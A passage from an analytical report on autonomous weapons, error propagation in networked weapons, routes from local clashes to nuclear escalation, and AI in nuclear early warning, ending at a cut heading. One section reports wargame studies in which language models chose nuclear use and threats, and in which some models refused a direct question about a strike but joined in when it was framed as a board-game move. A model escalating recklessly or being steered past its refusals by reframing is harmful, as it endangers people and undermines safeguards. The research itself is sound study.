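Sociologist Charles Perrow's normal-accident theory holds that complex, tightly coupled systems will eventually have accidents however carefully people run them. Complexity means that parts interact in ways nobody foresees, and tight coupling means that one failure causes the next before anyone can step in. Scharre applies the theory to a Patriot missile accident in which interference, an automatic mode and an ambiguous order, each manageable alone, combined to kill a pilot.

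*Machine Failing* objects that people knew about many of the faults and could have fixed them. It blames the way the Army bought the software. The contractor turned the requirements into a design, built it, and let soldiers try it only near the end, when changes were too expensive. Better crews might not have helped much, because they would have had little time or information for deciding whether to overrule the software.

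The objection is convincing for the Tornado, where the main faults were known or easy to find. The F/A-18 fits Perrow's theory better, as *Machine Failing* acknowledges. An army therefore needs to involve operators early so that it removes the faults it can find. It also needs to limit how far an unforeseen fault can spread, which it can do by adding delays or by requiring separate approval before one unit acts on another's report.

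### The arithmetic of a shared flaw

Suppose that an army sends out 100 weapons, each of which makes one attack and has a one in 1,000 chance of choosing a wrong target. The average number of wrong attacks is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, whether the weapons fail independently or all fail together because of one flaw. The average hides a large difference:

| | Independent errors | One flaw shared by all |
|---|---|---|
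| Average number of wrong attacks | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one wrong attack | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 100 attacks are wrong | 1 in 10^300 | 1 in 1,000 |

If the weapons share a flaw, the army will usually see no errors at all, which may convince it that they are safe. When the flaw does cause a failure, that failure is a hundred times larger than a single error. This matters most if the harm grows faster than the number of attacks. For example, an ally may forgive one strike on its troops but leave the war after a hundred.

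Most real systems would fall between these cases. If only a tenth of each weapon's risk came from a shared flaw, the average would stay at 0.1, but the chance of all 100 failing together would still be one in 10,000. Scharre notes that people rarely all make the same mistake, because they tend to reach different conclusions in the same situation. Training can reduce that protection. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that found Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of their skill at keeping track of aircraft.

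An ordinary acceptance test measures the average, so it cannot distinguish between the columns of the table. A weapon with an error rate of one in 1,000 would complete 3,000 independent trials without an error only about 5% of the time, so a clean record in such trials is good evidence of a lower rate. But 3,000 trials on the same range, in the same weather and against the same decoys may amount to a few trials repeated many times. Testing more copies of the weapon would reveal manufacturing defects but not a flaw in the software they all share.

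Tests should vary the conditions more than the number of copies of a weapon, and should include groups of weapons that exchange data. Testers could feed in a false track and count how many units act on it before someone corrects it. The standard for approval should limit how many weapons may fail together as well as how often one may fail. An army should repeat the group test after changing any shared software, and install updates on a few weapons at a time so that a new flaw does not reach all of them at once.

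### From conventional software to nuclear decisions

A program can affect a nuclear decision without being part of NC3. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, gives two examples in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, an essay for the Arms Control Association. They are the image-recognition models of Project Maven, an American military AI programme, and language models that staff use to analyse a mission. He writes that the Air Force alone has more than 100 NC3 systems, and that many more conventional sensors and networks feed into them or could do so.

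In a hypothetical crisis, an image-recognition program wrongly marks several trucks as missile launchers leaving their base. An analyst uses a language model to summarise the day's reports, and the summary omits the program's uncertainty about the trucks. A planner relies on the summary and writes that a rival is dispersing its nuclear forces. When a warning satellite then reports a possible launch, the leader takes the planner's assessment as independent support. The warning system itself contains no AI, and the leader may not know that any AI was involved.

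Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also wants them to map the ways conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions, from the most likely to the most dangerous. He is warning about what could happen, not documenting actual cases, and he accepts that some of these effects may be little different from past ones, since staff have always passed on flawed reports. In September 2025, he considered language models too brittle and opaque for this work. They have improved since, but the case for disclosure remains, because a leader who does not know where two reports came from cannot tell whether they share a source.

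A 2026 RAND Europe study of strategic stability, commissioned by the British Foreign Office, found that non-nuclear command systems are becoming faster, more connected and more vulnerable. They increasingly depend on commercial satellites, cloud services and undersea cables, which the armed forces do not control. Cyberattacks and jamming are fairly easy to carry out and hard to trace, and they do most harm to forces that need constant coordination. A government that doubts whether its command systems and retaliatory forces would survive an attack may have a reason to strike first.

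RAND called the overall balance "potentially destabilising", a qualitative judgement with no probability given. The study also found that resilient, distributed command systems can strengthen deterrence. It considered shared research, technical standards and crisis channels more practical than a binding treaty. It recommended that Britain and its allies agree on common data formats and interfaces rather than common platforms, which would let their systems exchange information without all running the same software and sharing its flaws.

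### When a network makes weapons safer

The Patriot accidents suggest that connecting weapons can both prevent errors and spread them. The Tornado's crew might have survived if the battery had been better connected, because other units could have identified the aircraft, but the F/A-18's pilot died partly because connected units reinforced each other's mistake. The Defense Science Board found that air-defence systems could not exchange data reliably or match their tracks of the same aircraft, and it favoured more connection. It also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft and more control by operators.

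Networks offer two main benefits. Redundancy lets one sensor or launcher take over when another fails, and cross-checking lets one sensor correct another. Like the safeguards against an accidental launch, both depend on the parts failing independently. Two sensors that each raise a false alarm once in 1,000 assessments will both do so on the same assessment once in a million if their errors are independent, but once in 10,000 if a tenth of the first sensor's false alarms coincide with one from the second. As an example of failed redundancy, Scharre cites Japan's Fukushima nuclear power station, where a single tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators in 2011.

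Cross-checking works best between different kinds of sensors, such as a radar and an infrared camera, with software from different developers. Each report should include its source and confidence level, so that operators can recognise two copies of the same claim. Corrections need to reach every unit that received the error before it fires. A battery that loses its connection should have stricter limits on firing on its own, although this may lead to deaths during a missile attack.

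Operators also need to know how to use what the network gives them. In December 2024, while escorting an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two of the carrier's jets and hit one, whose two crew members ejected safely. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that the Navy's inquiry called the incident entirely avoidable. The inquiry cited miscommunication and found that the captain poorly understood the situation and that his team could not make up for it.

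### Spread of errors in the five systems

| System | How an error could spread | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Close-in gun | A software flaw common to every ship | Each gun uses its own radar and fires only at nearby objects |
| Loitering munition | The same faulty target library in a whole batch | Small launches; different software versions |
| Air-defence battery | False tracks, wrong labels and orders from other units | Independent sensors; crews who can question a report |
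| Warning classifier | Errors from conventional intelligence, passed on to leaders as confirmation | Separate types of sensor and software; reports that name their sources |
| Nuclear torpedo | A false warning that leads to launch, or a flaw common to every torpedo | Human approval before launch; unknown afterwards |

The gun is acceptable by this criterion because a shared flaw would cause harm only where a ship had a suitable target nearby. Loitering munitions are riskier in large numbers than one at a time, so permission to launch one should not automatically extend to 100. An air-defence battery needs approval as part of the network it will fight in, and again when that network changes.

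The AI model that classifies early-warning data needs the strictest test. Early-warning systems get much of their reliability from comparing satellites with radars, which detect different things. If a state ran the data from both through the same model, one flaw could make both appear to show an attack that was not happening.

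## How a local engagement could escalate to nuclear use

A faulty weapon in a local fight can start a nuclear war only if both sides react badly. The side that was attacked has to respond, the side that owns the weapon has to answer that response, and eventually a government has to decide that using nuclear weapons is better than waiting. Critics argue that autonomous weapons would remove some of the opportunities to stop along the way.

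*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) bases its argument about escalation mainly on swarms, large groups of drones that coordinate through software. SIPRI's 2025 paper focuses on software that advises commanders and on conventional weapons that can reach nuclear forces. The two papers point to five routes from a small engagement to a nuclear crisis, each of which depends on assumptions that may not hold.

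### An accident that looks like an order

Suppose two countries dispute an island, and one of them sends a loitering munition after a radar truck there. The munition hits a barracks instead and kills 12 soldiers. The officers who launched it know what they meant to attack, so they soon realise that it hit the wrong target. The other government knows only that its rival's weapon killed its soldiers. If it bombs the launch site in reply, the first country may decide that its rival wants a war.

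An accidental attack escalates this way only if the opponent thinks it was deliberate and retaliates before hearing an explanation it believes. When the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, China doubted the American explanation but did not retaliate with force. Autonomy could make an accident harder to explain, because engineers may need days to work out why the software chose that target. A government could also blame software for an attack it had ordered, and the more often governments did this, the less likely opponents would be to believe a true explanation.

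### Reactions faster than diplomacy

Altmann and Sauer imagine a political crisis in which two rivals have armed swarms close to each other. A swarm that waits for orders may not survive an attack, so its software has a fraction of a second to evade or shoot back. The software might misclassify a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame, or a sudden turn by the other swarm as the start of an attack.

Altmann and Sauer use a case from online retail to show that rival programs can set each other off in this way. In 2011, the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon kept reacting to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. Nobody bought it, and one of the sellers eventually intervened. In the American stock market crash of May 2010, in which high-speed trading programs played an essential part, automatic rules suspended trading. No authority can suspend the weapons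 of two rival states in the same way.

The argument assumes that both sides have weapons that are allowed to fire without human approval and keep them within reach of each other. Altmann and Sauer accept that it would not apply against an opponent without such weapons. They expect such opponents to become less common, because software is easy to copy or steal. They also cite Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, who said in 2016 that the United States might have to reconsider its own limits if a rival delegated more authority to machines.

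A battle between swarms would still be far from nuclear war, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes a possible link. A government may fear losing a fast conventional war before its leaders have time to think. It might then plan to launch its nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, before the enemy's weapons land, or authorise officers in advance to launch them. The speed of conventional weapons could therefore make a state's nuclear plans riskier before any fighting starts.

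### A lower cost of starting a fight

A leader who sends a drone does not have to explain a dead or captured pilot to the public. Altmann and Sauer argue that uncrewed weapons therefore reduce the political risk of using force, especially in democracies. They add that small drones can be cheap, and that a swarm is hard to defend against because it can attack from many directions at once. They concede that a low price does not necessarily lead states to use a weapon more often, but they think these features together reward whoever attacks first.

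In an October 2016 demonstration, the US Defense Department flew a swarm of 103 Perdix micro-drones. Altmann and Sauer estimate that drones of this size could carry a few hundred grams at most, which is too little to destroy a bunker but could kill a political leader or damage an antenna.

Lowering the risk to a state's own forces makes nuclear use more likely only if fear of casualties was previously keeping leaders from fighting, and if some of the additional clashes escalate. If a state uses drones in place of a bombing raid it would have ordered anyway, the number of clashes stays the same.

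### Threats to the ability to retaliate

Some conventional weapons have counterforce potential, meaning they can attack an opponent's military forces, including the nuclear forces it would need for a second strike. SIPRI expects autonomy to make these weapons better at finding and hitting mobile missile launchers, submarines and command posts. That would give the threatened government more incentive to strike first and might embolden its rival.

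This can happen even if the attacker isn't capable of a disarming strike. Altmann and Sauer say a swarm could damage antennas, sensors and air intakes. They argue that the mere possibility of a disarming strike would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous, even if the attacker had little confidence that it would work or little interest in trying it.

SIPRI thinks this danger differs greatly between states. Large and varied arsenals will probably remain secure in the near term because an attacker would have to destroy many hardened and dispersed targets. The smaller forces of India, North Korea and Pakistan may become more vulnerable. A state can also respond to this danger in peacetime by building more weapons or by widening the conditions in which it would use them. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine puts more emphasis on air attacks, explicitly including those by uncrewed aircraft, as a possible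 reason for nuclear use.

### Unclear signals of intent

Governments in a crisis try to show what they will and will not do, for example by moving ships or putting bombers on alert. Officers increasingly use software to interpret these moves. SIPRI distinguishes programs that describe a situation, programs that predict what will happen next and programs that recommend an action. Predictive programs can do well when physics determines the result, such as where a missile will land. They are much less reliable at inferring what an opponent intends.

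Suppose a state pulls its warships back 100 kilometres to show restraint. Its rival's software has learned from exercises in which ships withdrew before firing long-range missiles, so it reports that an attack is likely. An officer who trusts the report may put more forces on alert, which the first state then sees as a threat. A program that only describes the situation could have a similar effect if it left out the diplomatic message that came with the withdrawal.

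Human analysts also misread their opponents, so the argument holds only if the software does worse than they would or leads officers to stop checking its output. It also depends on nobody asking the other government directly, for example through a hotline.

### Reasons to expect less escalation

Horowitz, who also sets out the dangers, points out that many predictions of disaster assume that armed forces will act against their own interests. Commanders want weapons that work, and leaders want to keep control over escalation, particularly over nuclear use. Fear of accidents can also make them careful. In the United States, the difficulty of proving that AI is safe for critical systems has been a major obstacle to adopting it.

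Patriot's history is a reason for doubt. The US Army wanted that system to work too, and still deployed it with faults that its own tests had revealed. Nuclear forces may get closer attention, but the escalation routes described above start with conventional weapons.

Horowitz also questions whether AI will make nuclear forces easy to destroy. An attacker would have to find all of a country's mobile launchers at once, send their positions to its weapons and hit the launchers before they moved, while the defender did everything possible to hide them. He notes that nuclear-armed states already plan for wars that go badly, so a sudden conventional defeat need not undermine deterrence. He makes an exception for countries whose conventional and nuclear forces share command systems. Speed could even help if software recognised a threat sooner and gave a leader more time to consider it.

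Horowitz reconciles the two cases with a model of how trust in a technology changes. At first, people tend to trust it more than its performance justifies. After disappointments or accidents they may trust it too little, even as it improves, and with experience their trust comes to match its performance. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, distrusted breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked and were slow to adopt them. In a nuclear crisis, too little trust could lead officers to ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm. Horowitz considers the early period the most dangerous, when armed forces are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still has serious flaws. He calls the model notional and thinks there is too little experience to support even a weak empirical claim about AI and nuclear stability.

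Another argument for optimism is that losing a machine provokes less anger than losing a crew. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said the expected deaths would have been disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

The lower costs of using drones can make incidents more frequent, while milder reactions to their loss can make each incident less likely to lead to war. In a hypothetical example, two rivals have 10 incidents a year involving crewed aircraft, each with a one in 1,000 chance of leading to war, so the expected number of wars is 0.01 a year. If they switch to drones and the chance falls to one in 5,000, the expected number falls to 0.006 with 30 incidents a year but rises to 0.02 with 100. Evidence that leaders stay calm after losing a drone therefore doesn't alone show that drones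 make war less likely.

### Observations that would favour each side

| Route | Evidence that the danger is serious | Evidence that it is exaggerated |
|---|---|---|
| Accident taken for an order | A state retaliates for a machine's error before its rival can explain | States investigate first, and accept explanations even from rivals |
| Fast reactions | Two states' weapons exchange fire without orders | Armed forces keep human approval near a rival's forces, even at some cost in speed |
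| Cheaper fighting | States that acquire such weapons start more clashes | The weapons replace crewed missions, and the number of clashes stays level |
| Threats to retaliation | States raise their alert levels or delegate launch authority | States absorb attacks on nuclear-related targets without changing their nuclear plans |
| Unclear signals | Inquiries find that software misled officers about a rival's intentions | Officers with software judge intentions better than officers without it |

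The evidence so far is mixed. Ukrainian drones, some of them using AI, have struck Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar without provoking nuclear use, which supports the optimists. But Russia has given air attack a larger place in its nuclear doctrine, as the pessimists would expect.

### Wargames with human players

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, reports on a RAND wargame, an exercise in which people play leaders or commanders in an invented crisis and researchers study their decisions. The game was set in a future East Asia where the United States, China and their allies relied heavily on autonomous weapons. The speed of these weapons led to escalation that the players had not intended. Some players also switched weapons to autonomous operation to show their resolve. The researchers concluded that crewed forces may deter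 an opponent better than uncrewed ones, and that machines would probably be worse than people at recognising an attempt to de-escalate.

Because this was one game, it shows that a sequence of events is conceivable, but not how often it would occur. The weapons were also imaginary, so the game's designers decided their speed and behaviour.

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg put groups of national security professionals through the same crisis but varied whether the opponent shot down a drone or a crewed aircraft. The groups that lost a drone responded with more restraint. Altmann and Sauer cite a 2016 CNAS wargame as confirmation that uncrewed aircraft make leaders more willing to use force in the first place. The two results are compatible because the CNAS result concerns the decision to send a drone, while Lin-Greenberg's concerns the reaction to losing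 one.

Lin-Greenberg's result is also limited as evidence about autonomous weapons, because his players lost a remotely piloted aircraft and did not have to respond to a machine that had killed their own soldiers by mistake. The government in the island example has lost 12 people and has no obvious reason to be calmer just because the weapon that killed them was uncrewed.

### Language models in simulated crises

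Researchers have also replaced the human players with language models, which makes it practical to run many games. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models act for invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. SIPRI credits this study with finding that models were more aggressive than people, but two later papers attribute that comparison to Lamparth and colleagues (2024). That study gave models and human experts the same scenario, a crisis between the United States and China. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old.

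In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate simulation with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and chose what they would actually do without seeing the other's choice. They picked from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

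In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons aimed at forces in the disputed area. All-out nuclear war occurred only three times. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

One model, GPT-5.2, used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects.

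The accidents in Payne's simulation are its most relevant feature for autonomous weapons. The simulation occasionally replaced a leader's chosen action with a more violent one and disclosed the change only to that leader. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. Two of the three all-out wars began with accidents. In one of these, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes on military targets, and an accident turned them into all-out war. Gemini chose the third war deliberately.

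The simulation's rules prevented opponents from telling these accidents from ordered actions, so their failure to do so is no evidence of what real governments could discover by examining wreckage, intercepting messages or telephoning the other side. The design also encouraged escalation because each game produced a winner and the models were told in some scenarios that their opportunity might not come again. There were no human players for comparison, so the 95% may partly reflect how the game rewarded aggression.

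A later study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It tested eight models for CSIS and Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, on 76 crisis scenarios written by two specialists in international relations. In each crisis, the model advised a real nuclear-armed state and chose between no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, making up 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

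Payne's figure is the share of games that included nuclear use, while the later study's is the share of single decisions. An average game in Payne's study contained about 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games of that length would include it at least once. The difference in counting explains a good part of the gap, but not all of it. Payne's models also faced an opponent that fought back, while those in the later study answered a single question and never saw the result.

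The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of those questions, the same model sometimes chose a nuclear option and sometimes a non-nuclear one. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since nuclear doctrines differ, and some models mentioned China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

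The study has no human answers for comparison, and its multiple-choice format left out steps that a real government would try, such as consulting allies, sending a private message or asking for more information. In a small sample of questions, models could reject all the options, and they did so in 12 of 64 answers about crises.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) is the clearest example of how far a test's design can determine its result. Each of its nine models advised the only nuclear-armed country in a contest over an imaginary resource. The rules always made a nuclear launch the best move, so a model that launched may simply have identified the best move. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision appeared as a move in a board game. According to Jensen and colleagues,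 some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

These simulations reveal little about the weapons themselves, because the software in a ship's gun never has to choose between a threat and a concession. A test in which a chatbot launches missiles does not show how often a gun or a loitering munition will attack the wrong target, or how a real government would respond. The results are more relevant to staff who use language models to analyse a crisis or draft options for a commander. Because the models' answers are inconsistent, an officer who asks once and gets a moderate answer might have got one suggesting a nuclear threat on the next try. Before using such a program, an armed force would need to test the exact version, instructions and data that its staff would have, and compare the results with those of officers working without it.

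### Questions for an assessor

Wargames and simulations cannot supply a probability of escalation for a particular weapon, but an official deciding whether to approve one can still examine the steps that would have to follow a mistake. Four questions cover most of them:

- **What would the opponent think was attacked?** The answer depends on what the opponent can see, which may differ from what the commander intended. Analysts who play the opponent should answer it without being told the purpose of the mission.
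- **How quickly must the opponent respond?** A government that expects more attacks within minutes has less time to investigate than one that has lost a single truck. Its nuclear posture matters too. SIPRI notes that Russia and the United States keep some weapons ready to launch within minutes, while China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. Short distances, as between India and Pakistan, reduce the time further.
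- **Can the opponent tell an accident from an order?** A single stray attack is easier to explain than 50 at once. Records of the weapon's sensor data and its operators' commands would help, provided the opponent trusts them. Altmann and Sauer suggest tamper-resistant records of this kind as a way to verify a treaty, and the same records could support an explanation after an accident.
- **Does the target support nuclear forces?** The assessor should consider everything that the weapon could plausibly hit, including nearby radars, air bases and command posts that serve both conventional and nuclear forces.

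One risk factor may be tolerable if the others are absent. For example, an opponent may be unable to tell whether an attack on a fuel truck was an accident, but it can wait and ask. The danger is greatest when an attack appears to target nuclear forces and the opponent has only minutes to interpret it.

| System | What the opponent would think was attacked | Time to respond | Accident or order? | Nuclear target? |
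|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in gun | One aircraft or boat near the ship | Usually hours or days | Often clear from the location | Very unlikely |
| Loitering munition | Whatever it hit | Hours or days for a truck; perhaps minutes for a warning radar | Hard to tell | Possible, depending on the search area |
| Air-defence battery | An aircraft or missile | Days after a single error; much less if the battery keeps firing | Hard to tell, especially if several units fire | Possible, if it shoots down a nuclear-capable bomber |
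| Warning classifier | Nothing, until its owner reacts to a false alarm | Perhaps minutes once the owner puts its forces on alert | The opponent may not know that there was an alarm | Yes, if the owner launches at nuclear forces |
| Nuclear torpedo | A port, city or naval base | Possibly minutes, if more attacks seem likely | Probably impossible in time | Possibly, if it hits a submarine base |

The gun is relatively unlikely to cause escalation because it fires only at what comes close to the ship. The crew of another vessel can see where the incident happened, and a single burst doesn't threaten any country's nuclear forces. But its automatic mode is a poor choice during a tense encounter with a rival's aircraft, when one mistaken burst could start a larger fight.

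Whether an air-defense battery should fire automatically depends on where it is and what else is flying nearby. An officer could approve automatic fire against missiles over a remote base but require human approval near a border where a rival's bombers patrol. Pausing automatic fire after the first unexpected engagement would give both governments time to talk, but people could die during the pause if a real attack had begun.

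The classifier can cause escalation without attacking anything. If its false alarm leads the owner to disperse missiles and put bombers in the air, the rival sees only those preparations and may make its own. The owner's officers might then take the rival's preparations as confirmation of the original alarm. Once both sides have moved their forces, each has to persuade the other to stand down, even if the owner withdraws the alarm.

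The opponent would be very unlikely to wait for an explanation if the nuclear torpedo exploded in one of its ports. Even an unexploded torpedo found near a submarine base could look like preparation for a first strike.

The loitering munition is the weapon whose escalation risk depends most on its mission. Over a road far from any nuclear installation, a mistaken strike would probably destroy a vehicle and kill some soldiers, and the opponent's government could take days to decide how to respond. If the search area also contains a nuclear-warning radar, the commander should choose a different area or use a munition that can attack only after a person has confirmed the target.

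## AI in nuclear warning and launch decisions

AI could assist at every stage of nuclear command, from detecting a rocket's heat to planning a missile's route. Few analysts would allow or forbid it at every stage. Shanahan notes that many experts who fear AI will reduce human involvement in nuclear decisions also expect it to improve early warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of specialists, identifies both dangers and useful roles. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin of Stanford University points out that the public does not know how any country uses AI in nuclear command, so most of the debate concerns what states might do.

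### Sensing

An early-warning satellite has to be sensitive enough to detect every missile launch, so it also picks up other sources of heat. Software could help distinguish launches from these other sources. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a machine-learning program that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The program uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile. Other programs could compare a heat signature with those of past launches, or detect odd readings that suggest a broken sensor.

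Such a filter could pass along a false track with unjustified confidence, or discard a real missile because it was of a new type. Analysts mostly find this use acceptable if officers can check the result. Engineers can also use test launches to find out whether the software recognises missiles.

### Warning assessment and the false alarms

When a sensor detects something, officers have to decide whether it is an attack. After a series of false alarms, US senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated how officers made this decision. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes three levels of conference. At the first, duty officers at four command posts compared their data. At the second, more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined them. The third would have included the president.

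Between January 1979 and June 1980, the officers held 3,703 routine conferences at the first level and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four incidents reached the second level and none reached the third. Two of the four involved real objects. In one, a radar misread a falling rocket body as a launch, and in the other, one of four missiles in a Soviet training exercise seemed to follow a threatening course. The other two incidents began inside American computer equipment, so a better filter for satellite data would not have helped.

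The first computer failure occurred on 9 November 1979 at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Its screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live warning display. Nobody could reproduce the failure exactly. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, but the Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion.

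The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that, unlike earlier false warnings, this one had all the signs of a full-scale attack. Nothing in the picture itself gave officers reason to doubt it, but the satellites and radars had not detected any such launches.

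The second failure was easier to recognise. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later showed more. NORAD said it had no sign of them. Bomber crews started their engines as a precaution. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's screen began to show submarine missiles as well.

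According to Hart and Goldwater, officers concluded within minutes that the data were false, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. The alarm recurred on 6 June, when NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault.

Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip in a communications device. NORAD checked its lines by continually sending the other posts messages formatted like real attack reports, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of outgoing messages.

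In the best-known story from these alarms, a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, with a call reporting 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to telephone Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated the episode to November 1979 in its 2012 account, but the Arms Control Association dates it to 3 June 1980.

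Assessments also differ on how close these incidents came to disaster. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war. In 1985, GAO, Congress's auditing agency, told a congressional committee that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements could be right if the premature reactions were steps such as sending up bombers that could still turn back. According to the archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks the outcome might have been worse if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis.

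On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system falsely reported that the United States had launched several missiles, five in most accounts. Depp and Scharre (2024) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* that the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, doubted the report because the number of missiles was suspiciously low for an American attack and early-warning radars had not detected any. He correctly reported a malfunction.

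Neither reason was conclusive. Radars detect missiles some minutes after satellites do, so a lack of radar detections is weak evidence of a false alarm at first. An enemy might also fire only a few missiles to kill the leadership before a larger attack. Petrov had to combine weak evidence with his understanding of how a nuclear war would probably start. Depp and Scharre think AI often lacks this kind of understanding.

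AI's effect would have varied across these incidents. Lin argues that a program combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the 1979 alarm as a real attack, because a realistic exercise contains everything a real attack would. His conclusion depends on where the program got its data. NORAD's processed data would have shown a complete attack, but a program connected separately to each satellite and radar might have found that none of them had detected anything.

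In June 1980, an automatic comparison between the sensors and NORAD's messages would have exposed the error immediately, but that requires only a simple rule, not AI. Software that merged every feed into a single assessment could have made things worse by hiding the contradictions that made the officers suspicious. Analysts therefore accept AI in warning assessment only under certain conditions. It may help officers compare evidence, but the officers need access to the original data and the authority to reject the software's conclusion.

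### The chance that an alert is real

A warning system that detects 99% of attacks may still be wrong in 99% of its alerts, because attacks are so rare. The chance that an alert is real follows from Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability in light of new evidence:

P(attack | alert) = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

- **p** is the probability of an attack on a given day, before any alert. Statisticians call it the prior.
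- **d** is the chance that the system raises the alarm if there is an attack.
- **f** is the chance that it raises the alarm on a day without one.

With invented figures, the results are:

| Situation | Prior (p) | Detection (d) | False alarms (f) | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm period | 1 in 1,000,000 per day | 99% | 1 in 10,000 per day | About 1% |
| Calm period, better software | 1 in 1,000,000 per day | 99% | 1 in 100,000 per day | About 9% |
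| Crisis, original software | 1 in 1,000 per day | 99% | 1 in 10,000 per day | About 91% |

In a million calm days, the original system would produce about 100 false alarms and one real alert. Cutting the false alarms tenfold would still leave about 10 for the one real alert. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would barely change these numbers.

The crisis has a much larger effect because it multiplies the prior by 1,000, while the better software reduces false alarms only tenfold. Nobody can measure the prior, so leaders estimate it from intelligence reports, their rival's behaviour and their own fears. If the true chance of attack is still one in a million but a frightened leader puts it at one in 1,000, an alert with a 1% chance of being real will seem to have a 91% chance. More accurate sensors would not correct that mistake. AI could contribute to it by producing a misleading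 intelligence summary that convinces the leader an attack is likely.

A second type of sensor can help. Suppose a radar has the same detection and false-alarm rates as the satellites, and its errors are independent of theirs. If the radar should have detected any missiles by now but has not, the chance of a real attack falls from 1% to about one in 10,000 in the calm period. In the crisis, it falls from 91% to about 9%, which a leader might still find frightening.

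Actual false-alarm rates can be much higher than in the example. In the 547 days that Hart and Goldwater covered, four incidents reached the second level of conference, about one every 137 days. If false alarms came that often and the detection rate stayed the same, the chance that such an incident was a real attack would be about one in 7,400 with the calm prior and 12% with the crisis prior.

### Why there is so little data on attacks

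Nobody has launched a large nuclear missile attack, so developers have no data from one to train software on. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who support automation, acknowledged in 2019 that nuclear conflict allows no "iterative learning process" like the repeated games from which a computer learned to play Go. But in a later article, they wrote that the existing warning system collects abundant data for training algorithms on particular tasks.

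Developers can train software to recognise a rocket using sensor records of many test flights and space launches. But none of those launches was a nuclear attack, so the software cannot learn from these records how an attack differs from a test that looks threatening.

Testing has the same problem. To show with 95% confidence that a system's false-alarm rate is below one in 10,000 per day, its operators would need about 30,000 days (82 years) without a false alarm. Replaying old data would be faster but would cover only conditions the sensors had already recorded. To show with the same confidence that a system detects at least 99% of attacks, they would need about 300 real attacks without a miss.

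Simulated attacks can make up for the lack of data from real nuclear attacks only as well as their designers can imagine a real one. Software trained on simulations would also be especially likely to mistake a realistic exercise for a real attack if the exercise leaked into the live system, as one did in 1979.

### Decision support

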